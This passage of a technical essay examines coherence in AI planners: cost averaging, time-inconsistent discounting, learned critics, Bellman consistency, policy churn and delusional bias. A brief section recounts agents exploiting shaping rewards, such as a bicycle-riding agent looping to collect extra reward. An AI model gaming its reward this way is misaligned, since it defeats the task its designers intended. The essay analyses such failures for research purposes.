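Averaging the cost over sampled futures, as LeCun proposes, fixes this. Huang describes a version that needs less computation because it keeps only one typical future for each branch, weighted by the branch's probability. It gives the coin flip the correct score of 9, but would ignore any variation within a branch.

A planner that samples possible futures isn't necessarily an expected-utility maximizer, because it can combine the samples in some way other than averaging their utilities. EpicWorldModel measures how much its sampled futures disagree and gives a bonus to plans with uncertain results, so that the robot explores places where the goal might be hidden. Its success rate was up to 22% higher than LeWorldModel's on tasks with missing information. A bonus for variance can't be an average of numbers assigned to results, because the coin flip has a variance of 9 while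 each of its two results has a variance of 0 on its own.

A penalty for variance, which LeCun allows as a way to limit risk, causes a similar problem. Suppose a planner scores each plan by its average cost plus the variance of its cost. A plan that costs 0 or 4 with equal probability has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores 6. A plan that always costs 4 scores only 4, so the planner prefers it, even though the first plan never costs more than 4 and costs nothing half the time.

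The sampled paths also have to suit the cost being calculated. In another of Huang's experiments, a simulated object could turn up, turn down or go straight on. A model that chose the direction separately at each step had the correct spread of positions at every moment, but 99.6% of its sampled paths switched direction at least once. Making the model choose one direction for the whole path removed the switching. The faulty paths would still give the correct average for a cost like LeCun's F, which adds up scores for single states, because that average depends only on the spread of states at each step. But they would give the wrong probability of hitting something somewhere along the path.

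### A limit met on paper

Even a planner that averages its costs correctly can use only the costs it predicts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey drawing on 163 works, distinguish two ways in which a plan with a low predicted cost can turn out badly. The engineers may have left a hazard out of the cost function, or the function may include the hazard but the predictions underestimate it. They conclude that satisfying the internally represented cost condition does not show that the system predicted the real cost correctly, or that the condition covers every harm.

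The robot on the track shows how this can happen with a perfect cost function. If the engineers forbid plans that cost more than 4, the coin flip passes with a score of 0 and then breaks the limit whichever way the coin lands. Wang and colleagues also share Byrnes's concern that a search tends to pick plans whose costs the system underestimates. With a squared distance, scoring the average outcome leaves out the variance, which is never negative, so it can underestimate a plan's cost but never overestimate it. This biases the search toward the plans with the most uncertain results.

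Other cost functions can produce the opposite error. If a robot will pass an obstacle on either the left or the right, its average path may run through the obstacle. The planner would then reject a safe plan because of a collision that could not happen.

Averaging over accurate samples corrects both mistakes, but Wang and colleagues point out that a planner can stay within an expected-cost budget while allowing a small number of severe violations.

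### A delivery that is always due later

Replanning after each step reduces the harm from a bad forecast, since the robot sees the actual outcome and may have time to react. But it also lets the robot change its plan when nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose a robot has one parcel to deliver. Delivering it costs 2. Each step that the robot idles on its charging pad before delivering saves 0.1, and if the parcel is still there at the end of the planning window, the planner adds 5. With a window of three steps, it has four plans:

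| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Deliver at step 1 | 2.0 |
| Idle once, deliver at step 2 | 1.9 |
| Idle twice, deliver at step 3 | 1.8 |
| Idle three times | 4.7 |

The robot adopts the plan with cost 1.8 and takes its first action, idling. It then plans again for steps 2 to 4, gets the same four numbers and idles again. If the episode ends without warning after ten steps, idling has lowered the robot's cost by 1.0 and the undelivered parcel has added 5, for a total of 4.0. Delivering at once would have cost 2.0.

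Each of the ten plans had the lowest cost of those available, and each included a delivery. Yet in any three consecutive steps the robot idled three times, the sequence it had scored worst. The robot was right about the parcel and the charger at every step. It was wrong only about its own future actions, which an engineer could have worked out from its code, so the unannounced ending doesn't excuse its behavior. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls this kind of time inconsistency an artifact of bad planning, in which the agent incorrectly anticipates its own actions. A trader could make money from it by charging 0.05 for each postponement. The robot would pay every time, since each delay would still appear to save 0.05.

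V-JEPA 2-AC scores only the end of its plan. If the arm can reach the goal with a step to spare, a plan that pauses first scores as well as one that starts at once, so the choice depends on how the search breaks ties. If the goal is too far to reach within the planning window, the arm gets closest by starting immediately, so a plan that pauses first scores worse.

### Time-consistent discounting

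*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that puts things off in the same way. At each step it can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead always plans to collect at the next step, so it waits forever and earns nothing. An agent that multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay waits twice and then collects 3/4, because waiting again would be worth only 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72.

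They work out exactly which agents keep to their plans. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. Time consistency means that the agent's plans never change merely because time has passed, whatever its environment. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for every k, there is a constant α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

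The agent may rescale all its weights over time, but it can't change their proportions. The agent with a two-step window does change them, giving steps 2 and 3 the weights 1 and 0 at time 1, then 1 and 1 at time 2. The delivery robot's charge of 5 similarly moves from step 3 to step 4 to step 5, so the step at which the parcel matters is always two steps away.

The economist Robert Strotz had found a special case in 1955. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the only consistent choice is geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight by the same factor for each step of delay. Consistency requires the ratio between the weights on two dates to stay the same as the dates approach, so the ratio between neighboring weights must be the same at every delay. Many people don't discount like this. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100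 that day to $110 the next.

A short window doesn't always do much harm. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth and rarely show serious inconsistency, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove an upper bound on how much an agent loses by changing its plans, judged by its initial weights. The bound depends on how much the weights change from one step to the next. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts by 0.9 per step but ignores everything beyond fifty steps, the bound is about 0.09, out of a possible total of about 9. If it ignores everything beyond three steps, the bound is about 3.6, which guarantees nothing because the agent could have earned at most 2.4 within its first window.

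### End dates, commitments and terminal values

A fixed end date makes the delivery robot consistent. If it knows that the episode lasts ten steps and always plans up to the tenth, it idles nine times and delivers at the last step, at a cost of 1.1, the lowest possible. But Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that people usually don't fix an agent's lifetime in advance, because how long they run it depends on the quality of its output. They might well switch off the robot during its nine idle steps, before it delivers.

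The robot could instead carry out its whole three-step plan before making another, and deliver at step 3 for 1.8. But it would then be slower to react if someone stepped into its path. Engineers could let it replan only when it observes something it didn't predict. Here it would keep its plan, because nothing surprising happens.

A robot that predicts its own later choices can also avoid putting off delivery forever. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game against its future selves. For the delivery robot, one stable schedule is to deliver at step 3, 6, 9 and so on if the parcel is still there. At step 1 the robot can wait, because it knows it will deliver at step 3. At step 3 it has to deliver, because the next scheduled delivery, at step 6, is outside its window. Delivering at steps 1, 4 and 7 or at steps 2, 5 and 8 would be just as stable, so the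 robot needs a way to settle on one schedule. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that, for some patterns of changing weights, an agent that plays this game behaves in a way that no single set of discount weights can reproduce. Such an agent has no incentive to deviate from its plan, but it isn't maximizing expected discounted reward.

Geometric discounting avoids the game, and it has a natural interpretation as a constant chance that the episode will end after each step. Suppose that chance is one in ten, which makes the average episode ten steps long. If the robot idles once and then delivers, it saves 0.1, has one chance in ten of paying 5 for an undelivered parcel, and otherwise pays 2:

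−0.1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2.

Delivering now costs 2, so the robot delivers. It would face the same choice at the next step, so it would never have a reason to postpone. But discounting doesn't make the agent look far enough ahead for every task, because, as Hutter (2006) notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, every effective horizon is too short for some task.

The calculation looks only one step ahead, and it works because 2 is the correct future cost if the parcel is still there. A planner with an accurate figure of this kind, called a terminal value, for every state at the end of its window will behave consistently whatever the window's length. The controller of Latyshev and colleagues follows this pattern, adding a learned estimate of everything after the window to the discounted rewards within it. The estimate has to be quite accurate, though. If the delivery robot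 put the future cost at 1.7 instead of 2, idling would score 1.93 and the robot would go back to waiting on its pad. In LeCun's design, the critic would have to supply this estimate.

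## Incoherence in learned critics

Engineers write the intrinsic cost and can read it, but the critic's estimates of future cost come from training. Some of these estimates are wrong but consistent with one another, and a planner that follows them acts on false information without being incoherent. Others contradict one another, and a planner that follows them may incur costs only to return to where it started.

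### How a critic learns

A planner could do without a critic if it searched all the way to the end of its task, but each extra step takes more computation and adds to the world model's errors. Engineers therefore stop the search early and let a learned estimate stand for the rest. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, give the rule that one family of robot controllers uses. With costs in place of rewards, the planner chooses the actions that minimize

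F = c[0] + γ·c[1] + … + γᴴ⁻¹·c[H−1] + γᴴ·V(s[H]).

Here c[t] is the cost of step t, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and V(s[H]) is the critic's estimate of the total cost after the window. Lin and colleagues prove that looking H steps ahead makes the result less sensitive to errors in V than acting on V alone, by a factor of at least γᴴ⁻¹. This guarantee is slight, since the factor is 0.96 when γ = 0.99 and the window is five steps.

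LeCun would train his critic on records, by matching its estimate for a past state to the intrinsic cost that came later. Most reinforcement learning systems use a shortcut called bootstrapping. After a step from state s to state s′ at cost c, the algorithm adjusts its estimate V(s) toward c + γ·V(s′). Suppose a robot moves from a depot to a junction at a cost of 1, and the critic's estimate for the junction is 4. Without discounting (γ = 1), the algorithm moves the depot's estimate toward 5. The system can learn from single steps before a trip ends, but an error in the junction's estimate spreads to the depot's, and from there to the estimates for every place that leads to the depot.

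The estimates fit together when, for every state,

V(s) = the lowest value of c(s, a) + γ·V(s′) over the available actions a.

This is Bellman consistency, which compares the critic's estimates with one another and with the cost of each step. Meta AI describes the agent's ultimate goal as minimizing the intrinsic cost over the long run, so for LeCun's machine a loss by its own standards means extra intrinsic cost, whatever the critic's estimates are.

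### Wentworth's cache

To explain what this agreement between estimates achieves, John Wentworth treats a value function as a cache, a table of answers that a program stores to avoid working them out again. His first example is a table of Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If three neighboring entries are 3, 5 and 11, the table has been corrupted, and anyone can see this without looking at the other entries. He calls a table coherent when it passes every local check of this kind.

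He then imagines a game in which a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Only the final number counts toward the score. A player who holds 23 can keep it or change it to 22, 25 or 70. The value of 23 at turn 5 should therefore equal the highest of the values of 22, 23, 25 and 70 at turn 6. If every value passes this check, and the values for the last turn are the true scores, a player who always moves to the highest-valued number gets the best possible final score.

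The scores of the final numbers appear only in the check for the last turn. The checks for earlier turns are the same whatever the player's goal, so Wentworth concludes that the conditions depend on the environment and not on the goal. A critic can therefore be consistent and still serve the wrong goal. Suppose engineers want to send a robot to shelf 4 but score nearness to shelf 7 by mistake. A critic trained on that score may pass every check, and the robot will take the shortest route to shelf 7.

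The checks also restrict only long-run goals. If the player could earn points along the way, then any table of values V, however muddled, would be consistent with the step rewards

r[t](s) = V[t](s) − the highest V[t+1](s′) among the reachable states s′.

A player who follows the inconsistent table is then maximizing the sum of those rewards. Anyone who can choose the step rewards after seeing the table can always rationalize it, much as Shah's observer can rationalize a twitching robot. But an engineer who builds in an intrinsic cost fixes the cost of each step in advance, so an inconsistent critic's estimates conflict with that cost.

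Wentworth later turned the restriction to long-run goals into a theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. It assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action leads to and that only the final state matters. Under these assumptions, a policy can be optimal only when all final states are equally good if and only if its choices contradict one another across all of those states. Suppose a robot can reach any of ten depots at every step and always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, staying at the north depot implies that north is at least as good as east, and staying at the east depot implies the reverse. The same holds for every pair, so all ten must be equally good. The robot therefore isn't steering toward any outcome, though it loses no money.

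The proof involves no trader. It also extends to nearly optimal agents, whose contradictory choices show that two outcomes differ in value by at most a small amount. Wentworth calls the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty, and says that uncertainty about the current state destroys the proof. A commenter objected that the theorem assumes utilities over outcomes, which is most of what a coherence argument has to establish. When engineers build a cost on outcomes into a planner, they supply those utilities.

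The theorem rules out nothing if no two routes lead to the same state. A program that writes text one word at a time is always in a new state, because the state is the whole text so far. An observer can therefore score the finished texts so that every choice the program makes is optimal. Bellman consistency still restricts a critic in such a setting if engineers have fixed the cost of each step. Suppose a robot's only move from a depot costs 1 and leads to a junction where the critic estimates a remaining cost of 4. Without discounting, the estimate at the depot should be 5, so an estimate of 7 is inconsistent with the junction's, even if the robot never returns to either place.

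### Why nobody can pump a fixed critic

Suppose a robot replans at every step using a fixed critic that rates states. Standing still has zero cost, and every move has a positive cost. The robot has an accurate world model, doesn't discount, and always finds the plan with the lowest total cost, including the critic's rating of the final state. Let F[t] be that total for the plan it finds at step t, and let c[t] be the cost of the plan's first action.

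After taking that action, the robot can keep the rest of the plan and add one step of standing still at the end. The extra step is free and leaves the final state as it was, so this plan has a total of F[t] − c[t]. The best new plan can't be more expensive, and therefore

F[t+1] ≤ F[t] − c[t].

Each step lowers the planned total by at least the cost of that step. Suppose the robot drives in a circle and returns to its starting state. The best total from that state is the same as before, because neither the costs nor the critic has changed. But it must also have fallen by at least the cost of the circle, which is above zero because every move has a positive cost. Both can't be true, so the robot never drives in a circle.

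The critic doesn't have to be accurate or even Bellman consistent. If it rates a broom cupboard as better than every depot, the robot will drive to the cupboard and stay there. The proof also limits the robot's total cost. Standing still is always an option, so the robot's first plan costs no more than the rating of its starting state, and no later plan can cost less than the lowest rating anywhere. A robot that starts in a state rated 6, in a building where the lowest rating is 1, will therefore never incur a total cost above 5.

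This limit holds even when the search is imperfect, as long as the robot always keeps the rest of its old plan as a candidate. The robot might then waste a lap, but it couldn't circle forever. The result also covers LeCun's version of the rule, which adds up costs and critic estimates for every predicted state. If any state along the plan scored better than the final one, the robot would have done better to stop there, so the free step at the end of the plan never scores worse than the state the robot has just entered. The proof doesn't cover the delivery robot that never delivered, because idling saved it money.

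Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the same arithmetic in the 1990s. To speed up training, engineers sometimes give an agent small extra rewards for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal but rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward over and over. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs of this sort to extra rewards that are not differences in a score attached to states. If the score of state s is Φ(s) and the extra reward for going from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), then, ignoring discounting, the agent loses on one part of a loop whatever it gains on another, so no cycle yields a net benefit, as Wiewiora (2003) notes.

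### Ratings for actions

Many critics rate actions instead of states. The rating Q(s, a) estimates the total future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. An agent with these ratings needs no world model, because it can take the action with the lowest rating. The proof doesn't apply to this agent.

Suppose there are three rooms in a ring. In each room the robot can stay or move on to the next room, and the ratings are the same in all three:

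| Action | Rating | True cost of the step | Lowest rating in the room it leads to | Consistent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Move on | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The robot moves on because 4 is lower than 5. It finds the same ratings in the next room and moves on again. After three moves it is back where it started and has lost 3, and it will keep circling, losing 3 more each time around.

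The size of the loss follows from the inconsistencies. Let L(s) be the lowest rating in state s, which is also the rating of the action that the robot takes there. The Bellman error of a step from s to s′ is the consistent rating minus the actual one:

e = c + L(s′) − L(s).

When we add up the errors round a loop, each room's L appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and only the costs remain:

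e₁ + e₂ + e₃ = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 3.

The argument works for a loop of any length if there is no discounting. The money lost on a lap equals the sum of the Bellman errors of the actions the robot took. If every error is zero, the robot loses nothing on any loop, and if no error is larger than 0.1, it loses at most 0.3 on a lap of three rooms.

This is incoherence in the full sense of the money-pump argument. The robot could find its mistake using only the cost of a move and its own ratings, without learning anything about the rooms. Planning one step ahead would prevent the mistake. If the robot rated each room by the lowest rating in it, staying would cost 0 + 4 and moving would cost 1 + 4, so it would stay.

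Engineers could also replace each rating with the consistent one. Staying would then be rated 4 and moving on 5, the table would pass every check, and the robot would stand still. All six ratings would still be too high by 4, because a robot that stands still forever incurs no penalty. This error is harmless because it is the same for every rating.

### A critic that changes between steps

The proof also requires the critic to stay the same from one step to the next. Suppose a robot can move between its north and east depots using 1 unit of charge. It starts at north, and the critic rates north 3 and east 1, where lower is better. Staying scores 3 and moving scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the robot moves. A training update then changes the ratings to 1 for north and 3 for east, and by the same calculation the robot moves back. It has used 2 units of charge and is back where it started. If the updates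 keep reversing the ratings, it will move back and forth until its battery runs out.

Each move was the best one under the critic at the time. The robot turned back only if an update raised the rating of the depot it had just reached. If a lap ends with the same critic it began with, the robot can't lose more than the total by which updates raised the ratings of the states it was planning to end in.

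Whether this is incoherence depends on the reason for the update. A robot that drives to the east depot, finds it closed and drives back has learned something, and it lost money because it didn't know the depot was closed. But if it saw nothing new, and the update changed the east depot's rating only because the network had been training on unrelated data, the robot is incoherent, because its choices over the whole trip don't fit any one set of preferences over depots and money.

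Training on unrelated data changes ratings more than specialists expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn to play Atari video games by rating each possible action. In a typical run, a single training update, which used only 32 recorded steps, changed the top-rated action in about 10% of all game states. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Over a full run of ten million updates, such a network changes its choice about a million times in each state. Each update still changed the top-rated action in around 5% of states late in training, when the networks were no longer improving.

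Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. It continued when they fixed the training data, and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with the returns that the agent had actually received. Most switches were between actions that did different things. Of the changes they tested, only replacing the deep network with a linear formula greatly reduced churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that changes in the ratings and changes in the chosen actions reinforce each other during training.

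The games don't show how much this would harm a robot, because an Atari player can usually switch actions without penalty. Schaul and colleagues suggest that many switches are between actions with nearly equal ratings, and churn helped the agents explore. When they removed both churn and deliberate random moves, performance often collapsed. Engineers who want both exploration and consistency could let the critic learn during training and freeze it during each task, which restores the conditions of the proof until the task ends. A machine that learned continuously, as LeCun hopes his will, would need some other protection.

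### Choices that no single policy can make

Q-learning, a common method for training action ratings, moves each rating toward the reward of the step plus the highest rating in the next state. Ratings now estimate future reward, so higher is better. Each update assumes that the agent will take the top-rated action in that next state. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier found that these assumptions can be impossible to satisfy together, because a network of limited size may have no setting of its weights that makes the agent take all the actions its ratings depend on. They call the resulting error delusional bias.

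In their example, an agent passes through four states in a row, and in each it can stop or go on. Going on from the fourth state earns a reward of 2. Stopping at the first earns 0.3 and gives the agent a 10% chance of landing in the fourth. No other action is rewarded, so the best course is to go on every time, for a reward of 2.

But the ratings come from a formula with only two adjustable weights. In the second state, going on is rated 0.8w, where w is one of the weights, and in the third state it is rated −w. Stopping is rated 0 in both. If w is positive, the agent stops at the third state, and if w is negative, it stops at the second. It can never get through both, so the best policy it can express is to stop at the first state and go on only if it lands in the fourth. This earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

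Q-learning doesn't find this policy. A high rating for going on at the second state depends on the agent also going on at the third, which requires a negative w. But raising the rating at the second state pushes w upward. These updates conflict, and w settles at about −0.235. Going on from the fourth state also has a rating of −w, or 0.235, which is below the 0.279 rating for stopping there. The agent therefore stops even when one step from the reward of 2, and earns 0.3. When Lu and colleagues left out the conflicting updates, Q-learning found the policy that earns 0.5.

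The agent's estimates of its own future are incoherent. Each is reasonable if the agent will act as the estimate assumes, but no policy available to the agent satisfies all the assumptions together. Training may simply produce a poor policy, even if nobody can exploit the agent through a cycle of choices. In other examples from the same work, delusional bias made the ratings grow without limit or made the agent cycle between policies. In one example, an agent trained to maximize only the next reward earned more over the long run than one trained to maximize long-run reward.

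Lu and colleagues stress that larger networks, more data and more computation don't remove the problem, because every network of fixed size has combinations of choices that it can't express. Their remedy stores several values for each action, records the choices each value relies on, and discards any combination of choices that no setting of the weights allows. It provably finds the best policy the network can express, but it is impractical for large networks.

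In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) used a method that takes less computation, penalizing the network whenever it rated some action above the one that earlier updates had assumed. This improved play in a variety of Atari games, sometimes dramatically, and they take the improvement as evidence that delusion arises in practice. The evidence is indirect, because a penalty that discourages the network from changing its choices would probably also reduce churn.

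A planner can avoid some delusion because it chooses actions by searching. In the four-state example, a planner that looked four steps ahead would find the reward of 2, regardless of what the formula could express. LeCun's critic should also avoid the problem, because it learns from costs the system recorded rather than from an assumed best choice.

### Estimates for a different policy

Recorded costs have their own drawback because they reflect how the agent behaved at the time. If a robot used to take a slow route from the junction, a critic trained on those trips will overestimate the cost of being at the junction, even after the planner finds a faster route.

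Lin and colleagues found a related mismatch in TD-MPC2, a leading controller that combines a planner with a critic. During training the planner chooses the actions, but the critic estimates the reward that a separate policy network would earn. The critic overestimated reward, which made bad plans look good. Its estimates were about 15% too high for a simulated one-legged hopper, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 controllable joints.

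Lin and colleagues use a small example to explain why experience doesn't correct the critic's overestimates. From one starting point, the planner finds a real reward of 10 one step ahead and always goes there, so it never visits a state that the critic overrates. From another starting point, where it has to rely on the critic, it heads for the overrated state. An agent without a planner would have gone straight to that state and discovered the mistake. Their remedy, which takes fewer than ten lines of code, keeps the policy network close to the actions that the planner has taken, and it greatly improved control of the humanoid. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports the opposite error. When TD-MPC2 trained without its planner, the critic rated nearly all episodes the same, far below their true value.

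These are simply large errors. A frozen critic with such estimates could send a robot to the wrong place, but under the conditions of the proof it couldn't make the robot incur losses by going round in circles.

### Distances that stand in for a critic

LeWorldModel has no critic, so when the goal is beyond the planning window, it has to use the distance between the encodings of the predicted final state and the goal image in place of a critic's value estimate.

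In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, published in August, Singh (2026) tested how well it does so in TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot has to reach a target through a doorway. On Singh's copy of LeWorldModel, the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away. The world model's predictions were still useful 75 steps ahead, and the planner looked only 25 steps ahead, so the predictions don't explain the drop. But the distance between encodings stopped rising with true distance at about 80 units and started to fall beyond about 120, so a planner could move away from its goal while its score improved. Of the 37 failed runs, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began.

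Singh then replaced only the cost, using a small network trained on recorded runs, without position data, to estimate how many steps separate two pictures. With this temporal cost, the planner reached 98% of goals at both distances. With a simpler cost, the straight-line distance to the goal based on the dot's position decoded from the encoding, it reached 88% of the distant goals. The temporal cost was a worse estimate of distance in space, but it reflected the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, it was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while the original cost was 4% lower.

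*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in October. In TwoRoom, success with the original cost fell from 91% to 27% as the goal moved from 25 to 75 steps away, and in every failed run the dot got stuck in a region that scored well but was far from the goal. Giving the planner perfect predictions from the simulator didn't help, and quadrupling the number of candidate plans added at most 3.2 points on any of the four tasks tested. Replacing the cost with the length of the shortest path through a network of recorded states, each linked to its near neighbors, raised success in TwoRoom to between 95% and 100%.

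The trapped dot isn't incoherent. Its cost is a fixed function of the final state, it has found no plan within its window that scores better, and nothing it does leaves it worse off by its own standard. It is stuck because it plans only a short way ahead and has a poor guide. Bellman consistency shows what the guide lacks. Suppose the engineers added a cost of 1 for every step before arrival. The consistent score for a state would then be 1 more than the lowest score the dot can reach in one step. Every state except the goal would have a neighbor with a lower score, so a dot guided by a consistent critic could not get stuck. The distance between encodings fails this test, but the engineers never gave the dot a cost for time, so the fault is in the objective they wrote.

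Other researchers have trained the cost to behave more like a value function. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) changes the encoder so that distance between encodings matches the estimated cost of reaching the goal. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026), a cost trained on the time between states raised success on distant goals from 1.7% to 97.5%. With the time labels shuffled, it reached none of them, so the gain came from the timing information, not the extra network.

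A learned cost brings back the problems of learned critics. On the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers, planning with Singh's temporal cost reached only 34% of the distant goals, compared with 70% for the simpler position cost and 14% for the original. Singh attributes this to the temporal network having learned from encodings of real pictures, while the planner used it to score imagined states. The developers' world model predicted less accurately, and the network's error was 74% larger on that model's imagined states than on real ones. Training on both kinds of state reduced the gap to 11%, and the 34% was measured after that fix. This is plain error of the sort Byrnes feared, in which a learned component has to judge inputs unlike its training data. The experiment covers one simple environment and one training run for each version of the model, so the ranking of the costs may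 not hold elsewhere.

A planner with an accurate cost function can still choose badly if its world model's predictions favor the wrong action. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) took recorded steps and searched for nearby actions that the world model rated as better ways to reach the recorded result. When they ran those actions in a simulator, the outcome was farther from the recorded result than with the original action. The error was in the world model, which mispredicted the effects of actions, and not in the critic.

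Even with perfect predictions and the shortest-path cost, You and colleagues' planner reached only 36% of the most distant goals in a task where a simulated hand pushes a T-shaped block into place. They suspect that the encoder gives nearly the same encoding to states that differ greatly in what the robot can do next, such as a gripper holding a cube and a gripper a few millimeters away from it. Their cost also gives a path the same length in both directions, though knocking a cube off a table is much easier than putting it back.

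## Incoherence in policies trained to imitate a planner

Even with a perfect critic, a planner has to search before it acts, and searching is slow. A Mode-2 planner that considers 500 candidate sequences of ten actions at every step has to run its world model 5,000 times to choose one action. An amortized policy, LeCun's Mode-1, needs a single pass through a network. In practice the network does not always give the planner's answer, so a machine that uses both modes can act on two different rankings.

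### Turning searches into a network

Suppose engineers train a policy to steer a robot around pillars by copying the planner's recorded answers. Training reduces the average difference between the policy's answers and the planner's across all the recorded situations. The trained policy can act alone or propose candidates for later searches.

A policy can differ little from the planner on average and still differ greatly in particular situations. If only one recorded situation in 10,000 involves a pillar in a doorway, a serious mistake there hardly changes the average. The way the engineers measure the difference can also cause mistakes. Suppose passing a pillar on the left is as good as passing it on the right, and the planner steers −1 half the time and +1 the other half. If the training algorithm minimizes the squared difference, the policy's best single answer is 0, and the robot drives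 into the pillar. Scoring the average of two possible futures produced a similar error, but here every answer the planner gave was right.

A change to the cost function also separates the two modes, because the policy keeps following the old cost until someone retrains it.

### Paying for a swap and giving it back

Suppose a robot is waiting for its shift to begin. The shift will cost 4 if the robot starts with gripper A and 6 if it starts with gripper B. Until then, a trader will swap grippers on request. He charges 1 to give the robot A in exchange for B, and nothing for the reverse. The fast policy learned from earlier shifts, in which B was the better gripper, so the two modes behave differently:

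| Gripper in hand | Mode-2 (planner) | Mode-1 (fast policy) |
|---|---|---|
| B | Pays 1 for A, because 4 + 1 is less than 6 | Keeps B |
| A | Keeps A | Gives A back for B |

A robot that always used one mode would make at most one trade, and its choices would fit a single ranking of the grippers. But suppose the robot starts with B and alternates between modes. In Mode-2 it pays 1 to swap B for A, and in Mode-1 it trades A back for B, so it loses 1 in every cycle. No ranking of the grippers fits these choices, because paying to swap B for A means that A is better than B, and trading A for B means that B is at least as good as A.

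The trader may even be able to choose the robot's mode. LeCun's machine can plan only one thing at a time, so a trader can give the robot another problem to plan and offer the free swap while the planner is busy. The same thing could happen on a hectic day without anyone trying to exploit the robot.

Wentworth and Lorell described an agent with preferential gaps as a committee in which any member can veto a change. The vetoes sometimes prevent useful trades, but they also prevent the circle. The robot with two modes is more like a committee whose members take turns deciding alone.

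The robot's own cost function assigns a cost of 4 to keeping A and 6 to giving it back, so checking the policy's choice once would expose the mistake. The planner could also stop the losses by predicting what the policy will do. If the policy is going to give A back before the shift starts, buying A would cost a total of 1 + 6 = 7, while keeping B would cost 6. The planner would then keep B, and the robot would stop paying the trader but start its shift with the worse gripper.

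### Two modes in one language model

Meta's Vision Language World Model can plan with or without search. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues trained it mainly on descriptions of about 180,000 instructional and first-person videos (*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, 2025). Given the start of a video and a goal, such as cooking tomatoes and eggs, it writes a list of actions and describes how each one changes the situation.

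In the reactive mode, the model writes one plan from beginning to end and can't revise earlier steps. In the reflective mode, it writes several plans, and a second, smaller network called the critic gives each one a cost based on how well the whole plan serves the goal. The system then uses the plan with the lowest cost. Chen and colleagues trained the critic to give a higher cost to plans with shuffled steps or with steps from an unrelated task.

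The reactive mode learned from what people did in the videos, not from a planner's answers, so it is not strictly an amortized policy. But it shows what happens when one system can either answer immediately or compare its answers by cost.

Five people compared 550 pairs of plans without knowing which system had written each plan, and chose the one they would rather follow. Their choices determined each system's Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess, which started at 1,000. The reflective mode scored 1,261, Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger language model, scored 1,099, and the version labelled as reactive scored 992. The paper's abstract presents the difference between the reflective and reactive scores as a 27% improvement.

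That figure is misleading. A percentage of an Elo score means little because the starting value is arbitrary. Under the standard formula, a 269-point gap implies that people would choose the reflective plan about 82% of the time. A bigger problem is that the critic scored the model's plans in both versions of the experiment, and the "reactive" version used the plan with the *highest* cost, not one written straight through.

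The examples in Chen and colleagues' paper show how bad the highest-cost plans can be. For beef tacos, the lowest-cost plan starts by frying onions and garlic, while the highest-cost plan starts by adding 959 "existing ingredients" to a slow cooker. The highest-cost plan for a fish curry includes the step "Add significance." An ordinary reactive plan would probably be better than these, so searching probably gains less than 269 points. The experiment does show that people broadly agree with the critic's ranking, and that the model can write both good and absurd plans for similar requests.

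The search chose among 20 plans. Whether a longer list would help depends on the critic. Chen and colleagues tested it by adding irrelevant steps to complete plans and checking whether it assigned the lowest cost at the point where the goal had been reached. It did so in 97% of plans that came from the same kind of processed video as its training data. In plans from other collections, which listed actions without describing their effects, it did so in 50%, compared with 12% for guessing.

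A longer list is more likely to contain a good plan, but also more likely to contain a bad plan that the critic overrates. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is a bad plan that the critic scores as near-perfect. A list of 20 would include such a plan about 2% of the time, and a list of 2,000 about 86% of the time.

### A critic that rates the wrong mode

TD-MPC2, whose critic greatly overestimated the reward of a running humanoid, has both a planner and a fast policy. Its engineers train the policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly, not to copy the planner. The critic in turn estimates how well the policy will do. The planner scores a mix of random action sequences and sequences the policy suggests, then concentrates on the best ones. Each score includes the critic's estimate for the final state, so the policy influences the planner both by suggesting candidates and by affecting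 their scores.

Lin and colleagues call the cause of the overestimates a policy mismatch, since only the planner acts during training.

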